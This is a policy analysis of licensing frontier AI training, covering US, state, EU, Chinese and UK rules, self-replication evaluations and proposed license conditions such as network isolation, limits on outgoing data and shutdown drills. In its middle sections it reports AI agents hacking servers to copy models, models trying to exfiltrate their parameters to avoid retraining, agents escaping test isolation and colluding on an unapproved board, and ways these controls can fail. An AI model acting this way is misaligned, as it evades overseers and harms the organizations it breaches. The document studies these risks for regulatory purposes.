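Two definitions leave the scope of the power uncertain. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever such a risk exists, even if disaster is not close, though a judge might require more because of the word "imminent". A company could also argue that a training run has not produced a "frontier model" until it passes 10^26 operations. The government would answer that the bill covers developers who have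 only started training one, so Congress must have meant to include unfinished models.

The larger difficulty is practical, because the bill does not require developers to notify the department of each training run. The department would depend on incident reports, verifiers and summaries of internal use to learn of a dangerous run, and a developer in the lowest group would provide only incident reports.

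The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June export controls, because a company could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure. But an administration could still impose similar controls by citing a different ground, such as keeping a model from foreign intelligence services.

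A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be slowed or shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that an operator offers to others, and incidents are reportable only if they occur outside structured testing. The bill was a response to OpenAI's disclosure that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident, because the agent used an unreleased model and escaped from an internal test.

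### State laws and the fight over preemption

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that rely on reporting and audits, and none requires a company to get permission before training a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt these measures in federal law and override the state laws.

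The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its description of audits includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk to obtain "approval as a condition of" developing or training a model, so a state training license would probably be invalid. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

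The White House has opposed even milder state rules. In February it called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it, and argued on December 1 that states had acted because Congress had not (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

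The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and its sponsors increasingly disagreed. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not released the new text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

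Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The bill it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year. H.R. 9925 contains no such funding, so he may have meant the June draft.

### Europe, China and Britain

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will reach 10^25 operations, which can be before training starts. Only the Commission enforces these rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, impose fines and have the model withdrawn from the European market. These powers mainly concern the supply of models to that market, so it is not clear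 that the Commission can halt a training run.

China controls the public release of AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Officials can ask a provider about its training data and suspend a service that breaks the rules. In practice, a provider needs the regulator's clearance before launch, so the system resembles deployment approval. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train and test a model internally without going through this process.

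The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, but only by agreement with the developers. It has no legal power to demand access or stop a training run.

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to require a training license. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January, imposes safety duties on developers of very large models but does not require prior approval. A state trying to prove a customary duty to license training therefore has no national practice in AI itself to cite. The table compares the powers each system gives authorities over a training run.

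| System | Learns of a run before it starts? | Can inspect it? | Can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal rules now in force | Only if the developer volunteers | Only with the developer's agreement | No dedicated power; export controls have cut off access to finished models |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No; large developers register, but not each run | Through auditors for large developers and licensed verifiers for very large ones | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
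| California, New York and Illinois | No | Indirectly, through required reports or audits | No dedicated power |
| European Union | Sometimes; notice is due within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach 10^25 | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Can have a model withdrawn from the market; power over training unclear |
| China | Not under the rules for public services | Can question providers of public services about training data | Can suspend a public service; the rules exempt internal research |
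| United Kingdom | Only if the developer volunteers | Only with the developer's agreement | No |

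## How would a license target a model's ability to replicate itself?

S. 2938 would have the Energy Department analyze self-replication before recommending any license, but the bill includes no method of testing for it. To attach conditions to a training run, an authority needs a test that works on an unfinished model and a rule for what happens after a bad result. The most detailed published tests come from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which divided replication into smaller tasks and measured performance on each.

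### Testing the parts separately

Replication is possible only when a model works as an *agent*, which means that software runs the model's text as commands on a computer and feeds back the results. *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations published by the AI Security Institute in 2025, identifies four things an agent would have to do to replicate. It must obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own parameters, install and start a copy on another machine, and keep that copy running while people try to regain control.

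The tasks included opening an account with a cloud company, passing an identity check and moving a model's parameters past security measures. The institute ran them in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated banks, cloud companies and other outside services.

The best of the seven models tested scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. This scoring is generous, because a model needs to complete a task only once in ten attempts for it to count as a success. An agent that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. The models handled cloud companies' websites well, but all of them failed the identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic protections for the parameters and to set up lasting copies.

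Scores on self-replication evaluations have risen quickly. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

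A success rate of 60 percent on separate tasks is much less than a 60 percent chance of replicating. If a model had that chance at each of the four parts, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four in

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percent of attempts. The real figure could be lower, because an agent must also stay undetected throughout, or higher, because an agent that fails one step can often try again.

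According to the AI Security Institute, a model that cannot do all the parts of replication probably cannot replicate itself, but a model that can do each part may still fail to combine them. A licensing authority could therefore fairly let training continue after a low score and run a harder test after a high one. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as the institute noticed in a few of the more than 2,700 test records it examined.

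### Early claims from Fudan University

A few months before RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They instructed agents built on two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on the same machine. The agent based on Meta's Llama model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen model did so in nine. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model.

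Critics pointed out that the agents faced few obstacles. Each agent started in the folder that held its own files, on a computer with room for a second copy. It did not have to find money, break through any security or hide. Copying files and starting a program is ordinary work for a system administrator, and the agents did it on request. Ten trials per model is also a small sample. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

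In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group replied that earlier evaluations had tested only parts of the task, and that theirs was the first to test it from start to finish. Their criticism of testing parts separately is fair, but their complete task was much easier than escaping from a guarded data center.

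*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compared the Fudan group's 2025 study with RepliBench. Three co-authors separately rated how well each study measured replication, how much of the ability it covered and how far its results would carry over to the real world. They found weak evidence for the ability in the Fudan study and weak evidence against it in RepliBench, and rated the overall case "Speculative". The paper added that the most realistic evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, since nobody should release an agent on the internet to see whether it spreads. A government that insisted on such evidence before acting could get it only from an accident.

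### The results of 2026

The review by Uuk and colleagues covers studies found by August 2025, and newer models have done considerably better. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent.

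These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, so it produced a working copy in only 15 percent of all runs. An authority that wants to know what a model can do should still exclude refusals, because further training can remove them. The lower figure is better for judging how a model will behave if nobody tampers with it.

The researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents a downloadable Qwen model to install in place of the agents' own parameters, which their developers keep on company servers. Smaller Qwen models did copy their own parameters, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 percent of runs. From a single instruction, that model also spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine.

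The targets were easy because each server had one planted weakness and none of the defenses a company would normally install. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a poorly defended machine with chips powerful enough to run it, and Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main obstacle.

Breaking the results down by step helps in setting a limit. Opus 4.5 moved the parameters to the new server in 32 of 37 runs but got a working copy in only six. Three months later, Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 29. Most of the improvement came in the last steps, after the earlier ones had been reliable for some time. If the same pattern holds in harder settings, a license should require extra precautions once a model can do most parts of replication, because the next release may be able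 to do all of them.

In October Anthropic tested whether models could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models managed many of the steps but struggled with the full sequence, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed it after Anthropic removed some of the security steps. Based on these simplified tests, the company forecast that small models might replicate without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

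Small models create a problem for any license based on a compute threshold. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 60 trillion tokens of text to reach 10^25 operations and about 600 trillion to reach 10^26. Developers can therefore train such models without coming near the threshold in most of the bills. A training license could not stop these models from spreading, but it could reduce the chance that far more capable models spread. Those would be harder to find and could do more damage.

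### Would a model try?

All these experiments measured whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether they would try on their own initiative. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had no evidence of a model doing so.

Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its parameters out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5 percent. Air and colleagues also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they controlled a group of servers.

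That second result may reflect the job more than the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this type, in which an agent must keep a service available while an automatic process regularly shuts parts of it down. Starting more copies is an obvious way to do that job well. The behavior becomes worrying when the agent ignores limits on how many copies it may make or hides copies from the people in charge.

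Tests of a model's ability to replicate itself are a better basis for license conditions than tests of its apparent willingness, because a criminal could easily get around a willingness-based license by ordering an agent to spread. Tests of willingness can help show how urgently the developer needs to apply the conditions.

### Why look at training?

The Hugging Face breach that prompted the AI Kill Switch Act occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation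 was scored.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured evaluations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents were unauthorized access rather than self-replication, because the facts just described don't show a copy of a model running on an outside computer. The malicious package spread code that a model had written, not the model itself. The incidents do show that agents got past barriers two leading developers had relied on, and a model would need to get past similar barriers to replicate itself.

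The AI Security Institute found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on targets through their suppliers' software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested Astra before release and without OpenAI's filters on cyber requests, so the figure describes the model more than the product customers use.

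Like deployment approval, an order to suspend training could come too late to contain a model that can replicate itself. Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make, but they cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically need ten days to notice an intruder. Such an order would not stop copies already running on other people's machines. Anthropic said that a replicator of the kind it had studied would be "challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

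Still, while training only adjusts parameters to predict text, the model's output isn't connected to a command line, and the main threat is that a person will steal the model. The risk of replication begins when developers let the model operate software, either to test it or to train it on longer tasks. A developer could argue that it should need permission only for that stage.

The best reasons for reviewing security before training starts are practical, although most of the testing for replication belongs later. Engineers have to build the network, the access controls on the parameters and the shutdown system before the training run, and an inspector who first arrives four months into it may find faults that would take weeks to repair. The parameters are also valuable to thieves well before the model can act on its own.

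### Conditions that keep the model in

Isolation is the most direct protection. The license could require the developer to train and test the model on a network with no route to the internet, and to use simulated websites and servers for tasks that need them. An agent that found a flaw in the test software would then reach only other machines on that network. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated, so the authority should not accept a diagram of the network as proof. Before training starts, and again before the model first uses tools, the authority could hire specialists to try to send a message out of the network.

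A model could also escape from the testers' own laboratory. In October the AI Security Institute published a description of recent security changes to its environment for dangerous tests and the work that remained. If the authority takes a copy of the model away for testing, the authority's building needs the same protection as the developer's. Testing inside the developer's data center avoids moving the model.

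A second barrier protects the parameters themselves. The developer can encrypt them, require two people to approve any transfer and limit how much data may leave the building. The limit works because frontier models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If outgoing traffic were capped at 10 gigabytes a day, transferring a complete copy would take 200 days. Transferring a version compressed to a quarter of that size would still take 50 days, which gives the staff a good chance of noticing.

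These measures would hinder a human thief as well as a model, so the developer should want some of them anyway. They would not stop an agent from installing a different model elsewhere, as Claude and GPT did in the May experiments. An agent with internet access could send out a few pages of instructions and have a downloadable model carry them out. The copy would be weaker than the original, but a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow the agent down, and only isolation would stop it from doing this.

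### Conditions that tell the authority when to stop

Fixed checkpoints prevent a developer from training for months without finding out what the model has learned. The authority can schedule them by the number of computing operations completed, which the developer already counts. Records of chip use would let the authority check that count. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 calls for a plan that must include proposals for automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

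An unfinished model that has only learned to predict text will perform badly as an agent, so its test results will understate what it could do after a little more work. The testers should first train a copy to use tools and give it good supporting software. The AI Security Institute reported that in late 2024 such software raised average scores on a programming test by almost 40 percent compared with a basic setup. To keep the test safe, the agent can try to steal a harmless file the same size as the model's parameters.

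Setting the level at which training must halt is harder, because most of the skills a model needs to copy itself are also useful. Companies pay for coding assistants that can rent a server, move large files and start a program. If the license forbade any model that could copy itself when told to, it would forbid most good coding assistants. The license should therefore require a halt when a model can do things that legitimate users do not need, such as copying itself out of a defended network without permission and keeping the copy running while people try to remove it.

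The license should define this level as an ability and treat the tests as evidence of it. If it defined the level as a score, a developer could comply by running weak tests. OpenAI defines its own "Critical" level for cyberattacks by ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention".

Company policies give replication less weight than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and removed it as a trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. A license could restore the trigger, and a developer could not remove it by revising its own policy.

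### Conditions for the case that something gets out

A copy of the trillion-parameter model outside the data center would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run. Few private computers have that, so the copy would probably have to rent or break into a large server. Renting becomes harder if cloud companies check who their customers are. No model passed the identity check in RepliBench, which suggests that such checks can work. But the AI Security Institute expected better image generators to improve models' results, so a check that relies on a photograph will not be enough for long.

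The license binds the developer, so the legislature would need a separate law for cloud companies, such as one requiring the customer checks in S. 5616. A copy of the model could still rent machines in a country without such a law, or break into a server instead of paying for it.

Incident reporting helps others find the copy. At one hour per copy, a chain like the one in the May experiment could reach 72 machines before the FRONTIER Act's usual 72-hour deadline, if it kept finding targets. The license could require an automatic alert to the authority within minutes of an unexplained transfer of parameters or an unapproved outside connection, and a written account later. If the copy had gone abroad, other governments would need the warning too.

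An alert is possible only if the developer knows which copies are supposed to exist, which is not obvious in a company that runs hundreds or thousands of agents at a time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal from November, would require each new agent to be registered at the moment another agent creates it, and would prohibit unregistered copies. The rule has to exist in advance because agents can copy themselves too fast for a person to decide each case. The proposal would also make it possible to hold a legal person liable for what an unregistered copy does. A rogue copy would not register itself, but its absence from the list would make it easier to identify.

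Finally, the developer should rehearse a shutdown. In a timed drill on a day they did not choose, staff would cut the network connections, stop the agents and lock the saved parameters. A rehearsal can reveal that the only person with the right password is on vacation, or that stopping one system restarts another. This preparation helps limit damage from agents still inside the data center, but the developer still needs isolation because a shutdown cannot stop a copy that has left.

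### A worked license

Suppose a developer applies to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run will take

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. The run passes 10^26 operations after about 29 days. The developer plans to spend the first 4 × 10^26 operations on text and the last 10^26 on tasks in which the model uses software tools. The model has a trillion parameters.

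The authority grants a license with the schedule below. An independent laboratory runs the tests with the developer's help, and an official at the authority makes the decisions. The schedule counts only days of computing, so any pause delays the calendar dates that follow.

| Point in the run | Operations completed | What the testers check | What the developer needs to continue | If the check fails |
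|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0 | Isolation, protection of parameters, shutdown rehearsal, results for the developer's previous model | Written approval | Training does not begin until the developer has fixed the fault |
| Day 29 | 10^26 | The four parts of replication, separately | No objection within five days, during which training continues | Training pauses |
| Days 58 and 87 | 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 | The same parts, with harder versions | The same | Training pauses |
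| Day 116 | 4 × 10^26 | The whole sequence in a defended test network; second shutdown rehearsal | Written approval before any training with tools | Training with tools does not begin |
| Day 130 | 4.5 × 10^26 | The whole sequence again | Written approval | Training halts and the developer locks all copies |
| Day 145 | 5 × 10^26 | The whole sequence again; the list of copies | Written approval before internal use | The parameters stay locked in the data center |

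During the text stage, the authority accepts a compromise by letting training continue while the model is tested. The computer will complete another 1.7 × 10^25 operations in the five days of testing, more than the entire 10^25-operation run calculated at the beginning. If the model is dangerous, it will be slightly more capable by the time anyone knows. But it has no tools outside the testers' sealed environment, and stopping 100,000 chips is expensive. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour, each idle day would cost $6 million to $9.6 million. The compromise ends on day 116 because the model could act in the next stage.

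The license sets two levels. A model reaches the warning level when it has succeeded at least once at each of the four parts, even if on different days. Training may continue, but checkpoints become more frequent, at one every 5 × 10^25 operations or about 14 days, and the authority sends specialists to try again to break the model's isolation. A model reaches the halting level when it completes the whole sequence in the defended network without human help. Training then stops automatically. The official cannot prevent the stop, but decides whether and how training may resume.

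Testers make 300 attempts at the whole sequence on day 116. Each attempt needs 25 chips for the original and 25 for the copy, so 60 simultaneous attempts use 3,000 chips, or 3 percent of the data center. If an attempt lasts a full day, the series takes five days. If all 300 fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. With only ten failed attempts, they could be equally confident only that it is below 26 percent.

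Even a clean result leaves some risk. A group of 1,200 agents, as in the Hugging Face incident, could produce about a dozen successes with one attempt each if the true success rate were just under 1 percent. The tests also cover only the routes the testers thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own safety tests does not establish reliability across settings. The authority therefore keeps the isolation requirement in force whatever the results.

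Suppose that two of the 300 attempts succeed. The model has reached the halting level, so the developer must lock all copies and stop training with 10^26 operations remaining. The official then has 14 days to choose one of three options. The official can let the developer continue with a narrower set of tools and a stronger network, if the testers repeat the series under those conditions and no attempt succeeds. The official can instead let the developer keep the model as it is for research inside the sealed data center, or revoke the license and order the parameters destroyed. If the official misses the deadline, the halt continues, and the developer can go to court.

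Leaving the chips idle for those 14 days could cost the developer $84 million to $134 million, although it may use them for other work. The developer would therefore have a reason to press for a lenient reading of two successes in 300. To guard against this, the license states the halting level before the run begins, when neither the developer nor the official knows whether the model will reach it.

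## Could a licensing agency do the job?

The official in that example is examining the right training run, can interpret the test results and has the power to stop a very large company. Critics of licensing doubt that a real agency could do all this for long. If they are right, the duty of prevention could hardly require a license, because it is hard to call a rule appropriate if it cannot work.

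### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. In a sample of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60 times a year.

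If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a developer can match a run of 10^26 operations t years later with

10^26 ÷ r^t

operations. The table shows what this means at different rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 2.3 × 10^25 | About 3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 2 years |
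| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

At any of these rates, a licensing requirement that starts at 10^26 would soon fail to cover models as capable as those its drafters had in mind.

The lowest rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes 88 percent of the gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to a new network design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help more in larger runs, so a small laboratory would gain less from them than a company with a huge data center. Dangerous models might therefore take longer to fall below the threshold than the higher estimates suggest.

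A larger run does not always produce a better model, either. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had concentrated on *post-training*, the further training that follows the main run. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for the main run as for post-training, but new techniques from around September 2024 let them shrink the main run roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training.

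If a licensing threshold had fallen between the two models' training compute totals, GPT-4.5 would have needed a license and GPT-5, the better model, would not. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year. The mismatch between compute and capability may therefore have been temporary, but a legislature cannot know when another will occur.

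A rule can count the compute used in post-training, as the FRONTIER Act does. But a different company may do the post-training, starting from a model that anyone can download, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the main run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might, with repeated attempts, do a task that would require a 10^26-operation model to do in one. None of the threshold rules it surveyed counts that extra computation.

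### Moving the threshold or licensing the developer

The agency could keep covering the same capability if it were allowed to lower the threshold, but it would soon be licensing small projects. If the compute needed for that capability falls by two thirds each year, the threshold would have to fall just as fast. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, includes one that would require licensing or monitoring starting at 10^22 operations. A hundred of the chips described earlier could do that much work in three days, for $17,000 to $28,000 in rent. Many university groups could afford that, and the agency would receive far more applications than it could examine properly.

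*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US agency that would approve both the training and the release of large models, acknowledges this dilemma. It cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. It suggests tiered requirements, with simple reporting at the bottom and full review only for the largest runs.

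Tiers make sense because the first model to reach a new capability usually needs more compute than later ones. A high threshold would still catch that first model, and the agency could study it before models that need less compute appeared, though it would not have long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that frontier capabilities would be widely available without restriction in less than a year.

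The agency could also set the threshold by capability, using a developer's previous model as evidence. If that model could do most parts of replication, the developer's next run would need a license even if it were smaller. This works best when the agency can predict what a run will produce. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that officials could make rough predictions while progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Predictions will be less reliable if more of the progress comes from post-training or longer reasoning.

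Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Licensing developers would cover post-training and internal use without anyone having to count computing operations. A test for "large" based on users or market share would have missed OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, when it was relatively obscure. Spending on AI research is a better test, because a company has to spend heavily before it can train a frontier model.

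The best design is probably a license for developers above a spending threshold, with separate approval for their largest or riskiest runs. This would only delay the problem. Barnett expects that controls based on compute would become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. That possibility limits how long a license could work, but is a weak reason not to use one while training still takes thousands of chips.

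### What drug and nuclear regulators know

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs that have a stated use and that companies have tested on patients, in trials that can take up to a decade. Statisticians can estimate how often a side effect occurs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction of a reactor as well as its operation, so it has to judge something that does not exist yet, as an agency licensing AI training would. But it has a particular design and site to examine, and engineers understand how pumps and pipes fail.

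An AI agency would have much less evidence to work with. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell contrasted AI with "the world of large samples and well-defined risks in which approval regulation operates", a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes. They also raised what *Certified Safe* calls the *Lucretius problem*, in which officials assume that no future harm will be much worse than past ones. That mistake would be especially serious for a license meant to prevent an unprecedented accident.

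Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a crash test works because engineers know how cars crash, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer creates it. Developers also update their models often, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new license. The FDA has some relevant experience. It had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, and it has begun letting companies get limited future updates approved in advance. Those devices have narrow medical purposes, however, so the experience may not carry over to frontier models.

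These objections count more against deployment approval than against a training license. To approve a release, officials have to consider what millions of people might do with the model. To approve training, they can ask narrower questions, such as whether the network is isolated and who can copy the parameters. Engineers can check these things without the equivalent of a clinical trial. A frontier data center is more like a nuclear reactor than a drug, because there are few sites and an inspector can check the barriers even if nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster.

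Some of the evidence that was missing in 2024 now exists. At the time, Guha and colleagues could reasonably doubt that language models added much danger, because Wikipedia gave similar pointers to a would-be bioterrorist. Since then, AI agents have hacked real organizations during tests. When *Certified Safe* appeared, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed that level. Governments have also built testing teams, although their replication tests still rely on simplified conditions. The agency would therefore start with more knowledge than the critics expected, but without the large samples available for drugs.

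Carpenter and Ezell also saw a reason for companies to cooperate. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it needs to stay on good terms with the officials who will review the next one. AI developers are in a similar position because their models are soon outdated.

Finding qualified staff would be difficult. About 5 percent of Americans with doctorates in AI work for the government, compared with 9 percent of all doctorate holders, according to *Certified Safe*. The Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 experts. An AI agency could manage with fewer at first, since only a handful of companies train the largest models, and it could hire outside specialists for particular reviews. It would need many more if a lower licensing threshold brought in hundreds of applicants.

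### How much time and money licensing takes

Drug licensing can be slow, but it has become much faster. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*. Guha and colleagues report a similar fall for an overlapping period, but add that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence.

An 11-month review would be far too long for AI. At the rental prices given earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost $2 billion to $3.2 billion, more than the training run in the worked license. The developer could use the chips for other work, but its plans would go out of date. If efficiency triples each year, by the end of the review competitors would need only about a third as much compute for the same result.

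The agency would therefore have to decide in weeks. It could do so if it had already inspected the data center and started its review while the developer was still planning the run. In the summer of 2026 the US government cleared restricted models in 12 to 18 days, though it was reviewing finished models and had published no standard for them. A review before training would have less to test but more construction and security work to inspect.

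Compliance also costs money. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug or biological product to market, based on 63 products approved between 2009 and 2018. That figure covers all research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of the license itself. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, slightly more than half of it from fees that companies pay. The FDA oversees about 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities, so an AI agency overseeing a few dozen sites would need only a small fraction of that sum, and it could also charge fees.

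The history of nuclear power, the usual warning about overregulation, doesn't show how much a training license would slow AI. *Certified Safe* says that approval requirements held back the American nuclear industry, but acknowledges that it's unclear how much, because electricity generation stagnated more widely.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that setting up the agency would take months or years. In the meantime, a government that accepted the need for a license could use a stop power and compulsory testing. It could also adopt a few security rules immediately and add detailed standards as the agency gained experience.

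### Capture, competition and political favors

A license can protect the companies that already have one. Regulators are *captured* when they come to serve the industry they oversee. Guha and colleagues cite research linking physicians' lobbying to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations, which suggests that established professionals may want licensing because it keeps others out. AI companies have even more opportunity to influence the rules, because they employ most of the experts an agency would consult.

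Certification can fail even in a well-regarded system, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. According to *Certified Safe*, the company persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from one requirement, and it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. An AI agency could reduce this risk by publishing every exemption and repeating a random sample of the developer's tests itself. The agency would still depend on the developer, but the developer would run a greater risk by submitting a false result.

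Guha and colleagues fear that smaller developers could not afford the licensing procedure, which would leave frontier AI to a few large firms. They also worry that fewer outsiders would be able to find flaws in the models. Whether smaller developers could afford a license depends heavily on the threshold at which one is required. Renting the chips for a 10^26-operation run would cost about $174 million to $278 million, so anyone attempting it could pay for a license. At 10^25 operations, the rent is a tenth of that, and the legal and testing costs could discourage a start-up. *Certified Safe* suggests subsidizing new entrants with fees from larger companies.

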